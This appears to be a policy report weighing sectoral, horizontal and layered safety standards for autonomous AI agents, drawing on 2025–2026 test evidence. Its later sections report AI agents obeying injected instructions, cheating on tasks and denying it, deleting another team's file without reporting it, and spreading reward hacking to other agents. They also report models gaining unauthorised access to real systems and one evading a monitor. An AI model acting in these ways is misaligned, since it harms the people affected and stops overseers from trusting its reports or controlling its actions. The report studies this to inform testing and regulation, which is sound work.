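# Sector-by-sector or horizontal: how safety standards for autonomous AI agents should be set

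## What is a safety standard for an AI agent, and what makes it sectoral or horizontal?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by using other software, with little human involvement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its programme on AI agents in February 2026. Its opening notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, described agents that work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

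None of these abilities is specific to one industry. A company can sell the same agent to a hospital, a bank and a private household, which are all subject to different rules. This has led to a dispute over whether agents should follow horizontal standards, a common set of requirements that applies wherever an agent works, or sectoral standards, which each regulated field writes for itself. Many existing safety standards combine the two in layers.

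### What an agent does

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of an AI agent. An agent plans by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and choosing their order. It calls tools, such as databases, web browsers or other companies' services, which distinguishes it from a language model that only produces text. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, though products range from those that require approval for every action to those that never require it. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment. It also checks the results and adjusts by retrying, changing course or handing the matter to a person.

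NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers only systems whose actions cause persistent changes outside the agent itself, and excludes chatbots and document-search assistants that do not act autonomously. The terminology for systems of several agents remains unsettled. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a larger objective, while NIST treats "agentic AI" and "AI agent" as synonyms.

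An agent is also different from the model it runs on, which is the trained network that generates text and decisions. NIST describes an agent system as at least one such model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. Often one company makes the model and another builds the agent, and as Nannini and colleagues point out, EU law then regulates both the model and the agent, with separate duties for each company. This split matters for any standard. A model developer can train a model to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them). But whoever builds or installs the agent decides whether it has permission to delete records, so a test of the model alone cannot show whether it does.

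The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the legal duties attached to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk under the Act. A customer-service agent with much the same internal design mostly requires disclosure to its users, unless it contributes to credit or insurance decisions.

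A hospital and a bank might install the same office agent, which reads files, updates records and sends messages. The hospital uses it to handle referral letters and patient records, and the bank uses it to handle loan files and customer accounts. The model, scaffolding and tools are identical, but a wrong update can delay a treatment at the hospital or block a mortgage at the bank.

### What counts as safety, and what counts as a standard

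*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Safety therefore depends on context even in the field's most general document, so a single numerical risk limit would be hard to justify for every hospital and bank.

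The guide defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Much of what an office agent can get wrong falls outside that definition, such as disclosing a diagnosis or wrongly marking a loan applicant as in default. NIST instead approaches agents from a security perspective and considers threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, including threats from a model that pursues the wrong objective without having been attacked. A safety standard for agents needs to cover both kinds of harm.

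The US Food and Drug Administration's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* follows ISO/IEC in defining a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standard-setting in Europe, adds that compliance is not compulsory. Standards are also voluntary under World Trade Organization rules, where the mandatory equivalent is called a technical regulation (American National Standards Institute, 2022).

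Experts from industry, universities and civil society, rather than governments, write most standards, working in the committees of standards bodies. The international bodies are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. Europe also has CEN and CENELEC, which work through national delegations, and ETSI, which companies join directly. In the United States, private organisations do much of this work, including UL, which is best known for product-safety testing. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) instead offers voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. Private standards also exist outside the formal system. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) accepts that these can be valid for their purpose, but says they lack the disciplines of formal international standards.

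Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permission. A long document full of "should" therefore gives an auditor very little to check.

### Four kinds of requirement

A *management system* requirement concerns how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets requirements of this kind. Such a requirement might oblige a hospital to keep a register of every AI agent it runs, with a named person responsible for each. An auditor can confirm that the register exists without watching an agent work.

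A *development process* requirement concerns the steps a maker follows in building one product. In the usual form, which Bisconti and Galisai describe, the maker lists the hazards, ties each hazard to a control, and ties each control to a test. For the office agent, one entry would list the hazard of a malicious instruction inside an incoming letter, a control such as requiring approval before any message goes to a new address, and the test of that control.

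A *product performance* requirement specifies what the finished product must do. The ISO/IEC guide recommends stating these requirements as a measurable property with a value. Its example is a braking system that must stop a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h within a set number of metres. For an agent, the requirement could limit how often it obeys instructions planted in a specified set of test files. This kind of requirement is the hardest to write for AI. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once proves little. They suggest that laboratories report safety measures with confidence intervals and the variation between runs.

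An *interface or protocol* requirement specifies how systems connect. NIST is funding research on agent identity and authentication, and a rule in that area could require an agent to log in to a records system with its own credential, rather than an employee's, and to state on whose behalf it acts. A hospital and a bank could use the same rule word for word, but it would not cover whether the agent's updates to the records are correct.

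"A standard for agents" could mean any of these four kinds, so two people who disagree about whether it should be common to all sectors may have different kinds in mind.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Simple adoption is the weakest route. A company follows a standard because it finds the content useful or wants to reassure customers, and it can stop when it likes.

When a hospital writes a standard into its purchase terms, the supplier has a contractual duty to the hospital to meet it, whether or not the law requires it. Public buyers are particularly influential. The European Union regulation notes that, under procurement law, public authorities must refer to recognised standards in their technical specifications where these exist. It also provides a way for them to cite specifications from other bodies in information technology, where formal standards often lag.

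Regulators can also publish supervisory guidance, a nonbinding statement of good practice that examiners or reviewers use. The first page of FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations." A firm may depart from such guidance but should expect to explain why.

Recognition goes a step further, because the regulator names a particular standard and agrees to accept it as evidence. Under the FDA scheme, a device maker can submit less test documentation if it declares conformity with a recognised standard, though the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, warns that a declaration is not always enough for approval. The agency can recognise all of a standard, part of it or none, and aims to answer requests for recognition within 60 days. Using a recognised standard is optional, but in practice firms may have less choice. When the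 FDA recognised CR515, a document on the cybersecurity of AI-enabled devices, the quality consultant Eric Henry told 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment managers, that he expected firms would have to show they had built its considerations into their design files. A regulator can also make a standard mandatory by incorporating it into a rule by reference. The FDA did this with ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, in a regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026, 24x7 reported.

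The EU has its own way of giving standards legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a *harmonised standard* to support a particular law, as it has done for the AI Act. If the Commission then cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. A published standard that the Commission has not cited carries no such presumption. A company can still ignore a cited standard and prove compliance another way, at its own expense. International standards do not gain this status automatically. For example, the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act's quality management duty, and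 requested a new standard for that purpose.

### Horizontal, sectoral and layered

A horizontal standard applies to a technology or activity wherever people use it, while a sectoral standard applies to one regulated field. A layered arrangement adds a *sector profile* to a common standard, with measures, limits and evidence specific to one field.

Electrical engineers used horizontal standards long before AI agents existed. IEC's *The preparation of safety publications and the use of basic safety publications* (2019) describes how one committee is given a "horizontal safety function", the task of writing about a safety matter common to many products, so that other committees do not each have to write their own version. The IEC does this to reduce duplication and contradictions, shorten documents, and help engineers from different disciplines understand one another. Machinery standards have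 a similar hierarchy. ANSI describes type-A standards for basic concepts and type-B standards for generic matters, and type-C standards cover particular machines.

Yet the older horizontal standards were written for different readers. A presentation to IEEE 802, the committee behind the main local-network standards, reproduces the scope of one IEC basic safety publication. That publication is intended for other standards committees, explicitly not for manufacturers or certification bodies, and its requirements bind only where another standard refers to them. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, addresses any organisation that uses AI, and no product committee adapts it for a hospital or a bank first. People who cite electrical safety as a precedent for horizontal AI standards sometimes overlook this difference.

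Standards can also be more or less horizontal. A standard can cover all connected software, all AI systems or only agents, and agents fall under all three. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adaptation. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, is sectoral to an outsider, but someone who makes only infusion pumps would see it as general because it covers every other kind of medical device too.

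A standard's breadth affects who assesses the risk. The ISO/IEC guide distinguishes standards whose drafting committee has already assessed specific, known hazards from those that leave the assessment to the manufacturer. The committee for a narrow product standard can assess the hazards itself. A standard covering every agent in every workplace will mostly have to leave that work to the manufacturer, because its committee cannot know what the agent's tools will affect.

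Bisconti and Galisai argue for layered standards because, in their view, horizontal AI standards can prescribe methods, processes and the form of the evidence, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They therefore want the common standard to leave "hooks" for sector profiles. A clinical profile for a triage tool could take the common robustness tests and add minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it correctly clears). A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. Bisconti and Galisai propose this design but do not report a trial of it on an agent.

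### Who writes it, whom it covers, who enforces it

Arguments about sectoral standards often conflate three choices: who writes the standard, which products or organisations it covers, and who checks compliance and acts on non-compliance. Each can be sectoral or horizontal independently of the others.

The UL 2900 series has both horizontal and sectoral parts. UL wrote the general part, UL 2900-1, for network-connectable products of any kind, and UL Solutions, its testing business, mentions both refrigerators and infusion pumps as examples. UL says a further part covers medical devices and health information technology. The FDA, which regulates medical devices but not refrigerators, recognises both parts.

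| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | Who gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 2900-1 | UL | Any network-connectable product | FDA, by recognition, for medical devices |
| UL 2900-2-1 | UL | Medical devices and health IT | FDA, by recognition |
| ISO 13485 | ISO | Quality management for medical devices | FDA, by a binding rule |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | High-risk AI systems across many fields | The EU, by presumption of conformity once cited |

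A sector regulator can enforce a horizontal standard. A bank supervisor, for example, could in principle accept a common agent standard that others wrote. Standards bodies seldom enforce the standards they write. IEC states that it does not attest conformity and leaves that to independent certification bodies. Checking whether a standard has been met, known as conformity assessment, may involve a test, an inspection, a certificate or just the supplier's own declaration.

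Splitting the roles in a layered scheme makes inspection harder, because the evidence for one agent comes from both the common standard and the sector profile, and the inspector has to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that controls may be missed when the sector's authority and the digital authority each assume the other is responsible. With the office agent, the hospital's device regulator might leave prompt injection to the AI authority, while the AI authority might consider it a clinical safety matter.

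## What are the arguments for each approach?

Governments have not settled on either approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts ten jurisdictions that have AI provisions in sector-specific instruments and ten that rely on horizontal AI instruments alone. Most of the arguments come from debates about AI laws in general rather than standards for agents. They mostly apply to agent standards too, except that standards can supply the detail missing from a general law, while a general standard leaves that detail to each company.

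### The case for horizontal standards

Common standards make the most sense if agents fail for the same reasons wherever they work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) argues that although AI applications are diverse, their risks often involve the same themes of transparency, robustness and accountability. The case is stronger for agents, because a hospital and a bank may run the same model in the same scaffolding. If the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter, it will probably obey one hidden in a loan application, so separate committees for health and finance would end up writing the same test.

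The argument for horizontal standards assumes that failures come mostly from the parts agents share, not from the workplace. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt, in Anthropic's offices, lost money. A later version with improved oversight tools did much better there, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Supporters of sector standards can point out that the new surroundings made the losses worse. Supporters of horizontal standards can reply that users in both places could talk the agent into bad deals, a weakness that a single common test could look for.

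Developers also object that they cannot build one product to meet many different sets of rules. The European Commission made this case in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which compared separate sectoral laws with one horizontal law for high-risk systems. It warned that separate laws might define AI differently and place inconsistent requirements on a system covered by several of them, while uniform requirements would allow "inexpensive and reusable compliance procedures". The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument for replacing differing state laws with one national standard set by Congress, although it opposes a single federal AI regulator.

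This objection holds only if the rulebooks contradict each other or demand the same evidence in different forms. If they only set different limits, a developer can often handle them through settings. The office agent could require approval for each payment at the bank and for each change to a medication list at the hospital, while running the same code in both places. The Commission itself judged the sectoral option cost-effective, because it would impose costs only where someone had identified a specific problem.

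Another argument for horizontal standards is that sector regulators don't protect everyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found significant gaps in the British system, which relies on existing regulators. According to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute considered "large swathes" of the economy unregulated or only partly regulated, with nobody clearly responsible for scrutinising AI there. An agent that manages a private inbox could easily fall into such a gap.

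Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how many agents work outside the traditional regulated sectors. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, software engineering accounted for nearly half, while finance, customer service, sales and a few other fields each accounted for no more than a few percent. The figures cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and counting tool calls inflates the share of programming because a coding agent may edit the same files repeatedly. Some of the software engineering may also fall within a regulated sector, since a coding agent may be writing software for a medical device such as an infusion pump.

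The best reply is that a gap in sector standards justifies only a fallback standard, which could apply solely where a sector has no standard of its own. The Commission described EU general product safety law as applying only where sector legislation has nothing more specific. A similar fallback would cover agents in private inboxes without changing anything for hospitals and banks.

Finally, few people know how to test agents, so it may be wasteful to spread those people across a dozen regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, and that only some of them work on safety or compliance. Senior technical posts there paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a private organisation that evaluates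 models. National authorities are recruiting from the same small group of people.

If a central office struggles to hire, separate sector regulators competing for the same experts would probably do worse. But regulators can share experts without sharing a standard. China's AI rules target particular applications, yet several use a single national registry of algorithms, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. A shared testing laboratory could likewise serve regulators with different standards. The argument for a central office also depends on AI knowledge being the scarce skill, but a specialist in language models may know very little about how a hospital ward handles a referral.

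### The case for sectoral standards

The main argument for sectoral standards is that the error people will tolerate depends on the use. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies this to AI decisions about people, arguing that each sector's rules have their own rationale, so lawmakers should start from the sector and ask how its existing law falls short. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical version of the argument. A video filter for children should block anything doubtful, even if it also blocks harmless videos. A shop's theft detector may tolerate false alerts if that helps it catch most thieves. The two systems need different trade-offs, so no single error target suits both.

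The sector is not necessarily the right unit for setting standards, because tools within one sector can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers built on the same general type of neural network. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. They trained the other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. In both cases, they measured how far the same score fell. This supports limits for each use, and perhaps a common measure, more than it supports one standard for all of medicine.

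Governments that favour sectoral rules tend to emphasise the regulators they already have. The White House wants Congress to rely on existing bodies "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, who told Parliament in November 2025 that regulators can tailor their response to each context. The strongest form of the argument is that a medical device regulator can already take a product off the market, receives reports when patients are hurt, and employs people who understand clinical work. On this view, a new AI body would need years to acquire the same powers, reports and expertise.

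The argument rests on two doubtful assumptions, that these powers reach the companies behind an agent and that the regulator's staff can evaluate one. Burges Salmon's *Improving artificial intelligence governance in the UK* summarises an Ada Lovelace Institute report and quotes its finding that AI systems often "straddle regulatory remits". Gardhouse and colleagues add that an agent's model, tools and setting can together cause harm, with the relevant information scattered among several companies. A hospital regulator might see one misfiled referral and a bank supervisor one misdirected payment, without either learning that the same flaw in the model caused both. Sector incident data would be far more useful if regulators pooled them.

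Critics of the horizontal approach also complain of duplication. Ebers (2024) lists double regulatory burdens among the AI Act's problems and attributes them to its horizontal approach. A device maker that already has a risk file, a test programme and a quality system may have to produce a second version of each for an AI standard. European industry has also complained about having one product assessed twice.

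Assessing a product under two regimes may or may not be wasteful, depending on what each regime checks. One assessment might test whether an infusion pump delivers the right dose and another whether its software resists tampering, and patients need both. Where the checks overlap, the regulator can merge them. The European Commission planned in 2021 to check the AI requirements for medical devices and similar products within their existing conformity assessments. Sectoral regimes can also duplicate one another. The Commission expected enforcement to become more complicated for AI applications that fell into several regulated categories.

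The last argument is that standards written for everything become vague. Tamponi and colleagues develop it in most detail, using the example of robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs change. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no metrics or thresholds. When they wrote, the only international robustness standard that Europe had adopted merely surveyed methods for neural networks. The Commission's research centre has asked for a small number of horizontal requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", but Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same problem with accuracy, because a provider can learn from the standard how to measure it but not what level is good enough to put an agent on the market.

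Yet breadth may not be the cause of the vagueness. Bisconti and Galisai consider methods for evaluating AI immature in general, and a committee writing standards for hospitals would have no better methods than a general committee. Narrow rules can also be vague. China's regulation on recommendation algorithms covers a single application, but it requires providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The vagueness argument is strongest against performance limits shared across sectors and weaker against interface requirements, since a rule about how an agent logs in can be both universal and exact.

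### The layered position

Several of these critics favor combining the two approaches. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2023 that neither is fully sufficient on its own. Tamponi and colleagues propose common principles with domain-specific standards beneath them, plus a regularly updated repository of test methods. Bisconti and Galisai make the fullest case for a layered approach to European AI standards.

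Bisconti and Galisai point out that AI is usually one component of a larger system. The danger from a program that predicts equipment failure, for example, lies mainly in how operators read the prediction, whether false alarms make them stop trusting it, and how maintenance schedules change in response. They therefore leave the limits to sector profiles and only the methods, which include logging, to the common standard. For systems that trigger outside actions, they want logs to record each tool, its parameters and its output, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong.

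Sector profiles cannot redefine the basic methods, so laboratories can reuse their tools and skills across sectors. For the office agent, the common standard could require a test with planted instructions and specify how to report the results. The hospital's profile would set the maximum failure rate for an agent that can edit medication lists, and the bank's would set another for payments.

One weakness of this plan is that until somebody writes the profiles, the common standard provides methods but no limits, which is what critics of horizontal standards complain about. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring it for early signs of harm. That seems reasonable for an agent that sorts letters, but less so for one whose early mistakes could injure a patient.

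Deciding which authority checks each control is a harder problem. EU enforcement could easily produce the gap that Bisconti and Galisai warn of, in which each authority assumes the other is checking. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, unless one company made both the model and the system. If a vendor builds a high-risk hospital agent on another company's model, two authorities oversee different parts of it before any health regulator gets involved. The cross-training and cooperation that Bisconti and Galisai recommend would help, but somebody still has to assign each control to a named authority.

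### An illustrative cost model

A simple calculation shows when layering saves money. The numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a company sells one agent in *n* sectors. Work that every sector needs, such as basic security testing, costs *c*. Work specific to one sector costs *s*. Under a layered scheme the company also pays *k* in each sector for coordination, such as translating the common evidence into the form that the sector's regulator expects. The total costs are:

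- separate regimes: *n*(*c* + *s*)
- layered regime: *c* + *n*(*s* + *k*)

With *n* = 5, *c* = 10, *s* = 4 and *k* = 2, separate regimes cost 70 and a layered regime costs 40. The saving is (*n* − 1)*c* − *nk*. The sector cost *s* cancels out, so a high sector cost is not by itself an argument against layering. Layering costs more than separate regimes when *k* exceeds (*n* − 1)*c*/*n*, which is 8 in this example.

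| Sectors (*n*) | Separate regimes | Layered regime | Layering stops paying when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 22 | 5 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 140 | 70 | 9 |

A company that works in only one sector loses from any cost of coordinating common standards, while a general software company gains a good deal from them. A device maker and a software company that disagree about such standards may be disagreeing partly about their own costs.

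The calculation also assumes that every sector accepts all the common evidence. If each additional sector accepts only a share *r* of it and the company must redo the rest, the saving falls to *r*(*n* − 1)*c* − *nk*. In the five-sector example, layering breaks even when *r* is 25%, so separate regimes would be cheaper if hospitals and the other additional sectors each accepted less than a quarter of the common evidence a company had produced for banks.

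The model's most important omission is the quality of protection. A purely horizontal regime, with no sector work, would cost only 10 and look like the best choice, although it would set no error limit suited to any field. The model also leaves out the harm from hazards that everybody misses and from errors in the common standard. An error in the common standard would affect all five sectors at once, whereas five separate committees would probably make different errors. Finally, the model ignores regulators' costs, the delay while sectors write their profiles, and the money that established fields such as medical devices have already spent on their own systems.

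### Premises to test

The choice between the approaches depends largely on whether these premises are true:

- Agents in different sectors fail for the same reasons often enough for common tests to catch most failures.
- One sector's regulator can rely on a substantial share of the evidence that a company produced for another.
- Many agents that could do serious harm work where no sector regulator has authority.
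- Sector regulators have the powers and the technical staff to assess agents, including the models underneath them.
- Common standards are vague because they are broad, and not because methods for testing AI are immature.
- Authorities can agree on who checks each control, at a cost that does not cancel the savings.

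## Do agents fail in the same ways in every sector?

The case for horizontal standards depends on agents in different sectors failing for the same reasons. To test this, it helps to separate the cause of a failure in the agent or its set-up, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a document, from its consequence, such as a wrong dose, an unlawful refusal of credit or a deleted file. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents in different sectors share many causes of failure, but that failure rates can differ widely between sectors, even for the same model.

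### Causes and consequences

Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. The same weakness can therefore cause different damage depending on what the tools can access. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Cause | Hospital | Bank | Private inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Sends a patient's record to a stranger | Pays a fraudulent invoice | Forwards private messages |
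| Excessive permissions | Alters a medication list it only needed to read, leading to a wrong dose | Edits a loan file it only needed to summarise | Deletes a file it only needed to find |
| False report of success | Confirms an urgent referral that it never sent | Confirms that it froze a stolen card | Confirms a cancellation that failed |
| Ignoring limits | Changes an appointment without the required approval | Makes a payment above its limit | Clears folders the user did not name |
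| Errors passed between agents | A second agent copies a misread dose into a prescription | A second agent refuses a loan because the first wrongly recorded a default | A second agent books a hotel for the wrong night |

Excessive permissions usually come from whoever installs the agent rather than from the model, so a hospital and a bank can run identical software and face very different risks from excessive permissions.

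### Tests of the causes

Agents have been vulnerable to prompt injection in every large contest so far. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran a month-long public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, where participants tried 1.8 million times to make agents misbehave. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, across 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. The technology news site The Decoder reproduces one attack that led an agent to open another patient's medical record. Other attacks in the contest led to illegal financial transactions.

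A later contest tested agents against instructions hidden in material they read. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all. Models from different developers share some weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models. The overlap ought to be larger when a hospital and a bank run the same model, although the surrounding software might block an attack at one but not the other. These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the participants were trying to break them.

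Agents also give false reports in several kinds of test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated on a set of cybersecurity tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, and most would not admit it when asked. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents a related mismatch, in which a model refuses a request in its text but carries it out through a tool call. Someone who tested such an agent only by reading its replies would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

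Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers cheating more broadly, measuring how often agents take an illegitimate shortcut on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

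The tracker is not much help to a sector regulator. Gray Swan publishes data for each of the 11 test environments, but it organises its results by hazard, such as security or data protection, and not by regulated industry, so a hospital cannot look up a cheating rate for clinical work. Splitting the existing scenarios by sector would not solve this, because the estimates are already imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and using only a fifth of the scenarios would make the interval much wider.

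A low failure rate from one cause doesn't guarantee a low rate from another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating but were among the strongest on prompt injection. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of agents with tools, found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. If clinical or financial work is harder than the common test, that test's results could be too optimistic. In the benchmark study, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 87.7% in relative terms without reducing success at the tasks, so the people who install an agent can remove some opportunities for cheating.

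Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The behaviour carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

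If a hospital or bank uses several agents together, testing each one alone would miss most of the problem seen in these experiments. However, Vaid studied cheating on automated checks, and a mistake such as a misread dose might spread at a different rate.

### Failures that belong to no sector

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in security tests, outside any regulated sector. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions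 in nine of 43 runs.

Anthropic identified two underlying problems in the September cases. One was biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish the task. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of that case with added clues that nobody had authorised the action, the model went ahead much less often.

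An office agent could make the same mistake by treating every record it can open as one it may change. A health or banking committee would have had no particular reason to write a test for this, which is a good argument for a test common to all sectors. But a common test can only cover failures that someone has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. One of its newer monitoring methods would also have missed the worst incident, because the monitor accepted the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

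The incidents do not show how often such behaviour would occur in a hospital. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, on tasks that asked them to attack a computer system. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases that were similarly severe or worse. In a simulated copy of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

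Reports from ordinary users cover a wider range of settings but are less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions and 6.6% unauthorised access. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, many of the sources are websites that programmers use, and the collection sorts incidents by type of misbehaviour rather than by sector.

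### Does a failure rate in one field predict the rate in another?

Even if agents fail for the same reasons everywhere, a regulator needs to know whether a good result in another sector is evidence of how agents will perform in its own. The most detailed evidence comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and staff support at a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows the organisation's written policy and updates its records. Software checks whether the final records are right, including whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

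The following table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for four of the models:

| Model | Retail | Car insurance | Booking | Bank IT support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2 | 50.8 | 61.8 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6 | 8.3 | 21.1 | 35.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same success rate in retail, but in car insurance one succeeded about two-thirds of the time and the other about one time in twelve. An insurer could not have predicted this gap from the retail results.

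Across all 14 models that Li and colleagues tested without additional training, the rankings in different fields agree much better than this example suggests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, is between about 0.78 and 0.95 for every pair of fields when calculated from the published rates. Most of that agreement comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. Among the six best models overall, the correlation between retail and bank IT support is roughly zero, and Kimi K3 comes first in retail and last in bank IT support. A common test can therefore screen out weak models fairly well, but it is a poor way to choose among the good ones for a particular field.

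Results from other tests are mixed. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) found defects in 41.64% of 5,002 turns of agent activity in finance and 41.94% of 4,998 turns in healthcare. This is the closest match between two regulated fields, and it supports horizontal standards. But the paper counts each type of defect across both fields combined, so the similar rates could hide different problems. Unsafe behaviour, misuse of tools and unsupported claims each made up about a third of the defects, and in 99 cases the agent claimed a tool call that it had not made.

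*Mind the GAP* found much larger differences when it measured how often six models' tool calls were safe, with about 126 runs per model in each field. A Claude model acted safely in 98% of runs in human resources, 90% in pharmaceuticals, 80% in finance and 49% in software operations. GLM, a Chinese model, came second of the six in pharmaceuticals at 29%, but last in finance at 9%. The paper describes the fields' order of difficulty as consistent across models, but its figures contain exceptions. For example, GPT-5.2 did better in software operations, one of the two hardest fields on average, than in finance, pharmaceuticals or education.

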